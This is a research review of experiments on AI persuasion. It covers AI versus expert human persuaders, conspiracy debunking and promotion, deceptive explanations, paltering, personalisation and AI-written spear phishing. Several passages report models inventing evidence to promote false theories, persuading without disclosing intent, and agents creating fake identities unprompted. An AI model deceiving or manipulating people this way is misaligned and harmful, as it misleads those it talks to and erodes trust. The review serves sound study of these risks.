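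Newer models have been more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reports tests of seven models on 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger competition than advertisements. They recruited people with proven skill at persuasion and paid them to win. Participants typed to a partner about one of ten British policy questions without being told whether the partner was human or AI. The AI models were instructed to argue with information, the most effective approach in the *Science* experiments. They moved opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did.

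| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000, bonuses for each conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
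| 56 elite debaters | Their own choice of issues, eight paid hours of research, the same prizes and bonuses as the tournament winners | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

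Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human was and found none who reliably beat the AI.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The researchers gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI, because board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, with notes on how far each one had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

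They came back with messages that were 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. Measured against the AI's results in the same round of the experiment, the debaters' deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table has 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because it pools results from three rounds.)

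The researchers then limited the speed and length of the AI's replies. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The software now delayed each AI reply by about 92 seconds, and the instructions limited length, bringing the average to 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one.

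The AI was more persuasive than a well-prepared debater because it could say more than five times as much in each reply without making the other person wait, but it was no more persuasive per word.

### Information density

Information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation, is the obvious candidate for what makes AI persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, changes that made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is uncertain. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable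 differences in persuasiveness.

The contest with human experts supports the same account. Limiting the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, AI no longer had a significant advantage over humans.

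Information density can also explain why coaching helped so little. Coached debaters made only about 1.6 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about half a point, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. When the AI made 25 fewer claims, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, which suggests that each further claim adds less once there are already many.

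The restriction changed the length of the replies, the waiting time and the number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims. People may have lost interest during the 92-second waits, for example. A better test would hold length and speed constant and vary only the amount of factual content. In the existing data, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but persuaders who use many facts may also differ in other ways.

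Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each claim may add a little evidence. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular hearer finds convincing. Or hearers may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually. The experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, so they do not show whether the hearers were reasoning well.

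If the number of arguments works as a credibility cue, AI has made it almost useless. Someone who can produce thirty facts for a policy from memory has probably studied it, and may find it hard to produce as many against it. A model can do either on request, and in the *Science* experiments models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions. If a model would have produced thirty claims for either side, the number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the hearer's mind. The individual claims can still be good evidence if they are true, though many in the experiments were not. A hearer who receives only one side's facts should give them less weight because they were selected.

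The same approach worked for candidates as well as policies. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans took part, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, along with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American. The chatbots moved support in the direction the researchers chose, and part of the effect remained a month later.

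In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, attributes the effect in both to the number of factual claims the bots made. The voter experiments are weaker evidence for that explanation, because the bots were told to be "positive, respectful and fact-based" (Gizmodo, *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*) and so would naturally use facts to persuade. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding that purpose.

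On a telephone call, AI loses much of its advantage in quantity because it can't speak 300 words in a second. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a project by researchers at Brigham Young and Purdue universities, had about 4,300 Americans talk by phone with a speaking version of GPT-4o. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian press report on the resulting article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the AI asked for each person's view on defence spending or aid to the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Calls lasted only two or three minutes, but on average people's answers moved towards the position the AI had argued for.

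The experiment compared 14 synthetic voices but did not compare speech with other media, so it does not show how much less persuasive AI is when it speaks. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall. Female voices seemed slightly less persuasive when they argued for positions that people associate with men, but that result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated.

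### From opinions to actions

People can move an opinion slider without being willing to act on the issue, so in the final part of the contest with human experts, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. The model had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

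Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give and raised the average gift among those who gave.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments for AISI, with 14,779 people in the UK. They tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The models had instructions to get a signature without revealing that they were trying to persuade.

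A conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are shares of people, not points on an attitude scale, so the second result means about 20 extra signatures for every 100 conversations.

The petition study also suggests that information density can explain only part of AI's influence. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised the signing rate the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points. How much people said they had learned was closely related to how much their opinions changed, but not clearly related to whether they signed.

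Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This evidence is limited because the two experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, and the number of signatures varied little between strategies.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures increased mainly among people who already did, which makes the separation between the two effects more believable. Supporters do not need many facts to sign. A plausible explanation is that every strategy had the model encourage sympathetic people to sign, and that this encouragement caused most of the increase in signatures. An experiment that measures only opinions would hardly detect this kind of influence.

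### Paid participants, polite answers and fading effects

Nearly all these participants were paid to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion measures changes in attitude "under enforced exposure". Exposure in the *Science* experiments was not entirely forced, since people could leave after two rounds of messages without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. But they had signed up for a paid task, so the experiments don't show whether people would hold such conversations in daily life. Payment is less of a problem for the comparison with human experts, because the experts and the AI faced the same paid audience.

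Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Those answers are easy to guess after ten minutes with a partner who is plainly pushing one policy, and a control group that chats about recycling feels no such pressure. This could inflate the measured effect in every comparison with a control group.

Participants' guesses about the study's purpose explain the differences between persuasive conditions much less well. People who talked to the slowed-down AI had the same task and could guess the purpose just as easily, but they moved 4.2 points less. The donations and signatures also weaken this explanation, because participants had to give up money or an email address. They gave up little, though, and neither result shows that AI could get people to change their vote or give a large sum.

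Follow-up surveys are another check, since few people would remember months later which answer had seemed polite. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to AI or human experts five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval |
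|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Some of the change was therefore real and lasting, and AI kept a 1.5-point lead over the humans. The researchers take this persistence as evidence that participants weren't just being polite, and it is good evidence for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have been sincere changes of mind that wore off, as most effects of political persuasion do, or could have included some politeness from the start.

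The effect on donations did not last. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. That hardly matters to a fundraiser who has already received the first gift, or to a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election. But a campaign that starts six months earlier would lose most of what it gained unless it kept talking to voters. Participants had talked to a persuader only a few times, so the follow-up does not show whether regular conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

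## Whether falsehoods persuade as well as truths

AI persuades largely by supplying many facts. A true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it than a false one, so if people can tell good evidence from bad, a chatbot arguing for the true claim should change more minds.

The rival hypothesis is that anything that looks like evidence persuades equally well. Few people can check a statistic in the middle of a conversation, so an invented one would persuade them as well as a real one. Falsehoods could even be more persuasive, because real facts seldom strongly support a false theory, while a liar can invent a leaked memo that would settle the matter if it were real.

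### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first large experiments had AI argue only for the true side. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and the person's rating of their belief from 0 to 100, then argued against that evidence for three rounds. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

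In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and the effect was almost as large two months later. After the treatment, 27% of the treatment group were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. Influential theories had held that facts would hardly change conspiracy beliefs, because these beliefs satisfy psychological needs, such as a need for control or certainty. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

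Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria described in the article did not match the published analysis, and that a code-merging error had added rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. The point estimates above come from the original article. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

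Later work suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to make them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the debunking also worked on participants who thought the AI was human. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found in *Dialogues on Democracy* that a dialogue reduced Republicans' belief in election-fraud claims more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

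If debunking works mainly by supplying facts, it should be harder when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an irrelevant chat, the dialogues lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points, roughly half the effect in the 2024 experiments. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the model's arguments relied less on evidence and more on reasons to wait for it.

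In each experiment, another group read a list of the known facts, and their belief fell by only about 1 point. Facts therefore seem to work much better when someone uses them to answer a person's own reasons for the belief, although a conversation may also hold people's attention better than a list.

### Talking people into them

None of these experiments could show whether truth has an advantage, because the model never argued for the false side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and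 2% true, so arguing for them nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

In the first study, participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 points in favour of the false side to 1.0 point in favour of the true side, so truth had at most a tiny average advantage. The ordinary GPT-4o, tested in the second study, promoted the theories just as readily and was about as successful, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

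The fourth study tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table gives the results for every model that was allowed to invent evidence and told to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
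| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so the people it was supposed to mislead ended up believing the theory less. The other three raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, perhaps because the newer models wrote at least twice as much per conversation. When they argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the theories and Gemini when arguing against them, so these models show no consistent advantage for truth either.

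Truthful debunking more often produced very large changes. In the first study, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often produced small shifts, as if it had persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because a 40-point rise from the average starting point of 55 ends at 95, close to the top of the scale, while a 40-point fall ends at 15, which is further from the bottom.

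People who had been misled also liked the conversation more. They rated the AI's arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 among people who had heard the truth, and reported learning more new information. They found the AI more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups on a seven-point scale, by 0.52 points among the misled and 0.37 among the others. Finding the conversation helpful and informative was therefore a slightly misleading sign of the AI's honesty. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the honest AI had to challenge them while the dishonest one could agree.

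Before the misled participants left, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information. The participants then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second study was initially 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o presented invented evidence and fell to 10% after the correction.

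This is encouraging, but few people who are deceived outside a laboratory get a confession and an immediate point-by-point rebuttal. The correction may also not have fully undone the deception. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than people who were misled and then corrected. The comparison is rough because the corrective conversation had the narrower task of rebutting false claims. The debriefing was ethically necessary, but it prevented anyone from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

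Truth had a clearer advantage over falsehood in what people were willing to share publicly. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, and neither model's increase was statistically significant.

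Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share because spreading false claims can damage their reputation. If this holds outside the experiment, false beliefs acquired from a chatbot would spread less readily than corrections. However, the participants didn't post anything, and people may post less carefully than they say they would.

### What false reasons add to a false verdict

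A chatbot can mislead someone by declaring that a false claim is true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how much difference it makes when the AI also gives reasons. They had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. For about half the participants, the verdict came with an explanation written by GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. The researchers had selected the better explanations.

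One false headline announced that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was only that the organisation had mentioned no such event. The deceptive one described a national bus tour with a named campaign and a stop in Raleigh. There may be little to say truthfully about an event that never happened, but a deceptive explanation can include any amount of invented detail.

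The effect sizes appear in an earlier version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

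Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is limited evidence that lies are more convincing, because people who had already judged a headline correctly could change their ratings only a little when an honest AI agreed with them, but much more when a deceptive one disagreed.

Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when it did not follow from the explanation given. A hearer can check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons without looking anything up, but this check does not expose invented facts in a valid argument. Participants who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better at resisting deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

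### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The models in the conspiracy experiments were allowed to lie. In the 2025 *Science* experiments on British political issues, nearly all the models were instructed only to persuade, yet many of their claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI model rated 81% of them accurate. Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

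| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model choosing each reply, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on highly persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Models were highly persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but this instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

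The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A typical person in the most persuasive conditions therefore received about seven false claims instead of one, but also about 16 true claims instead of five.

These figures fit two explanations. The false claims might themselves make the models more persuasive, or the models might persuade by making many claims and make more mistakes as they do so. For example, a model that has already stated the well-known facts about a policy might add less certain ones, although the experiments did not test this.

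Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it became no more persuasive (the estimated change was −0.7 points). Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims.

The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which might be too little to show an effect even if lying helped considerably. Honesty differed much more between models in the conspiracy experiments, where Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini but raised belief more than either. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result would be surprising if persuasion depended mainly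 on the proportion of lies.

### Allowing only accurate claims

Costello and colleagues ran a stronger test in their third study, instructing the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued.

| Ordinary GPT-4o | Belief raised when promoting (points) | Belief lowered when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
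| Allowed to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the misleading effect by about 60% and had no clear effect on debunking. The two rows come from separately recruited groups, and the second was about 11 years younger on average. The age difference probably doesn't explain the result, since debunking worked about equally well in both groups.

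The instruction worked in two ways. The model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often argued against the theory as it brought in accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, the model promoted the theory but raised belief only 64% as much as when it could lie. By rough arithmetic, this weaker persuasion accounts for a little over half of the overall reduction, and the failures to promote the theory account for the rest.

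This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not make Llama more persuasive. One difference is that Llama argued about political issues such as taxation and healthcare, where plenty of true facts support either side. Fewer good facts support a conspiracy theory that is almost certainly false, so a ban on making things up weakens the case for it more. Lying may therefore add little when true supporting facts are plentiful and matter most when they are scarce. An experiment would need to vary both honesty and the available evidence to confirm this.

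The results don't fully support either of the original hypotheses. Truth had no consistent advantage in changing the average hearer's mind when the models could lie, but the true side did much better when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate. Hearers were responding to what looked like good evidence, which the instruction made harder to produce for the false side.

### Misleading with true statements

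GPT-4o raised belief in the theories even when instructed to be accurate. Some of its claims were still false, but belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations. For the models allowed to lie, belief rose by more than 10 points in the most accurate quarter. A chatbot can therefore promote a falsehood without relying on many false claims.

Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering". It works through selection, omission and emphasis. Suppose a chatbot wants to convince a resident that a town's new water filter is making people ill, and tells them three things:

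- Stomach complaints at the local hospital rose by 40% in the month after the town installed the filter.
- A court fined the company that built it last year.
- The council has refused to release the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

All three statements are true. The chatbot leaves out that complaints rose just as much in neighbouring towns without such a filter, because a stomach virus was spreading. The fine was for filing accounts late, and the council never releases minutes until the next meeting has approved them. The chatbot spends most of the conversation on the 40% and doesn't need to say that the filter caused the illness, because the resident will infer it.

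A speaker who states only true facts can still reverse the weight of the evidence by choosing which ones to report. Suppose there are 20 independent facts about a theory. Five of them are twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and the other 15 are half as likely. All 20 together have a likelihood ratio of 2⁵ × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 1 to 1,000 against the theory. The five favourable facts alone give 32 to 1 in favour. A hearer who starts with even odds and takes those five for a fair sample would put the probability at 97%, when the full evidence makes it about 0.1%.

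A rule against false statements does not prevent this, because the rule applies to each statement separately and the deception comes from how the statements are combined. A fact-checker would have to mark all three claims about the filter as true. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of individual claims from the "global" truth of the conclusion they support, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

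To stop the filter story, a model would have to judge the conclusion itself, or whether the omitted facts would change the resident's mind. GPT-5.2 acted as if it were making this kind of judgement when it argued against theories it had been instructed to promote. This is harder than checking facts because the model has to be right about the conclusion. That may be manageable for chemtrails, but on a disputed question, a model that is wrong would steer people away from the truth.

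## Personalisation, private information and relationships

Persuaders can also use what they know about a particular hearer. Suppose a nurse chats with a political campaign's bot. The bot has her occupation on file, so it argues for a tax rise by talking about hospital staffing. The same week, she gets an email that mentions her ward manager and the new rota and asks her to open a link, and a man who has written to her every evening for two months recommends an investment.

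The bot, the email and the man work in different ways, though people call all of this personalisation. The bot uses a fact about the nurse to choose an argument. The email uses facts to make a false story believable, and its sender doesn't need to know her opinions. The man may have started with no information, because he exploits the trust he has built up since.

### Choosing arguments to fit a person

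A campaign can tailor arguments to a voter by giving a model data about her, such as her age, politics or personality, and instructing it to choose the points and tone most likely to persuade her. Early tests had mixed results. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Matz and colleagues found that tailoring advertisements to psychological traits could make them more persuasive across products, health and politics. Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages of about 200 words on issues such as NATO and renewable energy, and found that tailoring produced mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive.

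The best-known evidence on arguments tailored to the individual is *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) by Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In the 2024 version, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal data about them. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards by 81.7% compared with a human opponent (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%). GPT-4 without the data raised them by 21.3%, though this could be due to chance. If a third of people had moved towards a human opponent, these figures imply that 48% would have moved towards GPT-4 with the data and 38% without it. Personal data did not help human debaters.

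In the *Science* experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They had a reward model use all of these data to choose each reply.

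On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any study. In the same experiments, one or two extra factual claims were associated with a gain of about the same size.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' 81.7% compares personalised GPT-4 with humans, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personal data. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data by the one without (1.817 by 1.213) gives a fairer comparison, which suggests that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. That estimate is imprecise because each condition had only 150 debates, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of 4% to 116%.

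The conflict also looks larger than it is because the measures differ. If the standard deviation is 25, a standard conversion turns a 50% increase in odds into about 5.6 points on a 100-point scale. The rough interval then runs from half a point to almost 11 points, and its lower end nearly reaches the *Science* result.

The comparison group and the small sample are the best explanations for the difference, although tailoring may also help more in a debate than in an ordinary conversation. The kind of data does not explain it, because Salvi and colleagues used basic demographic information, while Hackenburg and colleagues added people's own reasons for their views, which should have helped more. Other experiments suggest a small effect. The Zurich team's personalised comments on Reddit earned only slightly more deltas than its generic ones, and tailoring arguments to Republicans' values worked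 no better than tailoring the information.

The gain from personalisation is small partly because a "generic" conversation already adapts to the hearer. People tell the chatbot their objections as they talk, and it answers them. Data collected beforehand can add only what the conversation would not have revealed.

Models are also only moderately good at predicting what will persuade a particular person. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people talk with GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and then asked leading models to predict how far each person's belief had shifted. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. A model that makes errors this large about past conversations will often choose the wrong argument in a new one.

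### Using private facts to make a false story believable

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get people to open a link, install software or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message using facts such as the recipient's job, her duties or the name of a colleague. A generative AI model writing such a message has to make the request look like part of the recipient's normal work, without having to change her mind about anything.

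Heiding and colleagues ran an early test on 101 people, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Of the people sent generic emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for tailored emails written by human experts, 54% for those written by AI, and 56% for those written by AI and checked by a human. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and experts could differ by 20 percentage points. According to the journal version, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the AI's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

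Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger field test for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sending harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

| Email | Number delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
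| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The paper describes the tailored AI emails as almost three times as effective as generic ones, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a press statement from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives a factor of 2.4. The first figure fits a comparison with the generic AI email, and the second fits a comparison with the human one.

Both ratios probably overstate what tailoring added. Everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, but most recipients of generic emails had none. Among people with public information who received generic emails, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. A click rate of 10.0% is 1.3 to 3 times as high. This comparison is fairer but less precise, because each of those groups had only about 100 people.

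The AI emails did much worse than the human expert's, unlike in the 2024 test. The expert was a senior researcher in phishing and security, while the AI emails came from small models running on the researchers' own hardware. All staff had also been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. A criminal may care less about the lower success rate than about the price. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or about 30 cents of computing per click, whereas the expert spent about 29 minutes of work per click. In the 2026 version of the earlier test, researchers estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

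More information about the recipient did not make the AI's emails more effective. About 12% of people with little or a moderate amount of public information clicked, while those with the most public information clicked significantly less. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles until the telling details disappeared. Their evidence for this is weak, since the typical email kept nearly the same share of the words in a long profile (17%) as in a shorter one (18%). People with prominent public profiles may instead be warier, or more used to invitations from strangers.

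Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, looked more closely at which details help. They showed 180 working Americans phishing emails by GPT-4o and told them what the emails were. When the model had only their workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When it also had their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. These percentages are far above the click rates in the field test, so they are useful for comparing emails but not for predicting behaviour.

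Errors revealed many of the emails as fake. One participant noticed a reference to lesson plans, which were not part of the job. Others said such a request would normally arrive by phone or on Microsoft Teams, and 58 of the 62 comments about the choice of channel gave it as a reason for suspicion. Personal details may also make an attack harder for an organisation to notice. Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails included more personal details, while more would simply delete it.

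Models have improved since these experiments, and the gap between AI and the human expert may have narrowed. More capable models sometimes invent such stories unprompted. According to SAN's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’*, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests created fake identities even though nobody had explicitly instructed them to deceive anyone.

### Drawing out what people keep to themselves

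A phishing email can use only facts its sender can find, but a chatbot can ask its target for more. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes a 2025 study in which chatbots got people to reveal more about themselves. William Seymour, a lecturer in cybersecurity there, said the study showed a "huge gap" between people's awareness of the privacy risks and what they then shared. He thinks people are less alert to an ulterior motive because chatbots are still new.

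AI may also be good at concealing such a motive. In a talk on AISI's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reported that AI systems beat humans at deception. This does not show that AI is also better at working out what a person is hiding, which is a different skill. AISI warns that people may share sensitive information more freely when they don't know whether they are talking to an AI, which could increase the risk.

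### Building a relationship

A relationship gives the hearer a reason to believe the speaker that does not depend on any single message. People reasonably trust someone who has listened to them for weeks and never let them down. A model can supply the attention and warmth that such trust is based on, at any hour and to as many people as its operator likes.

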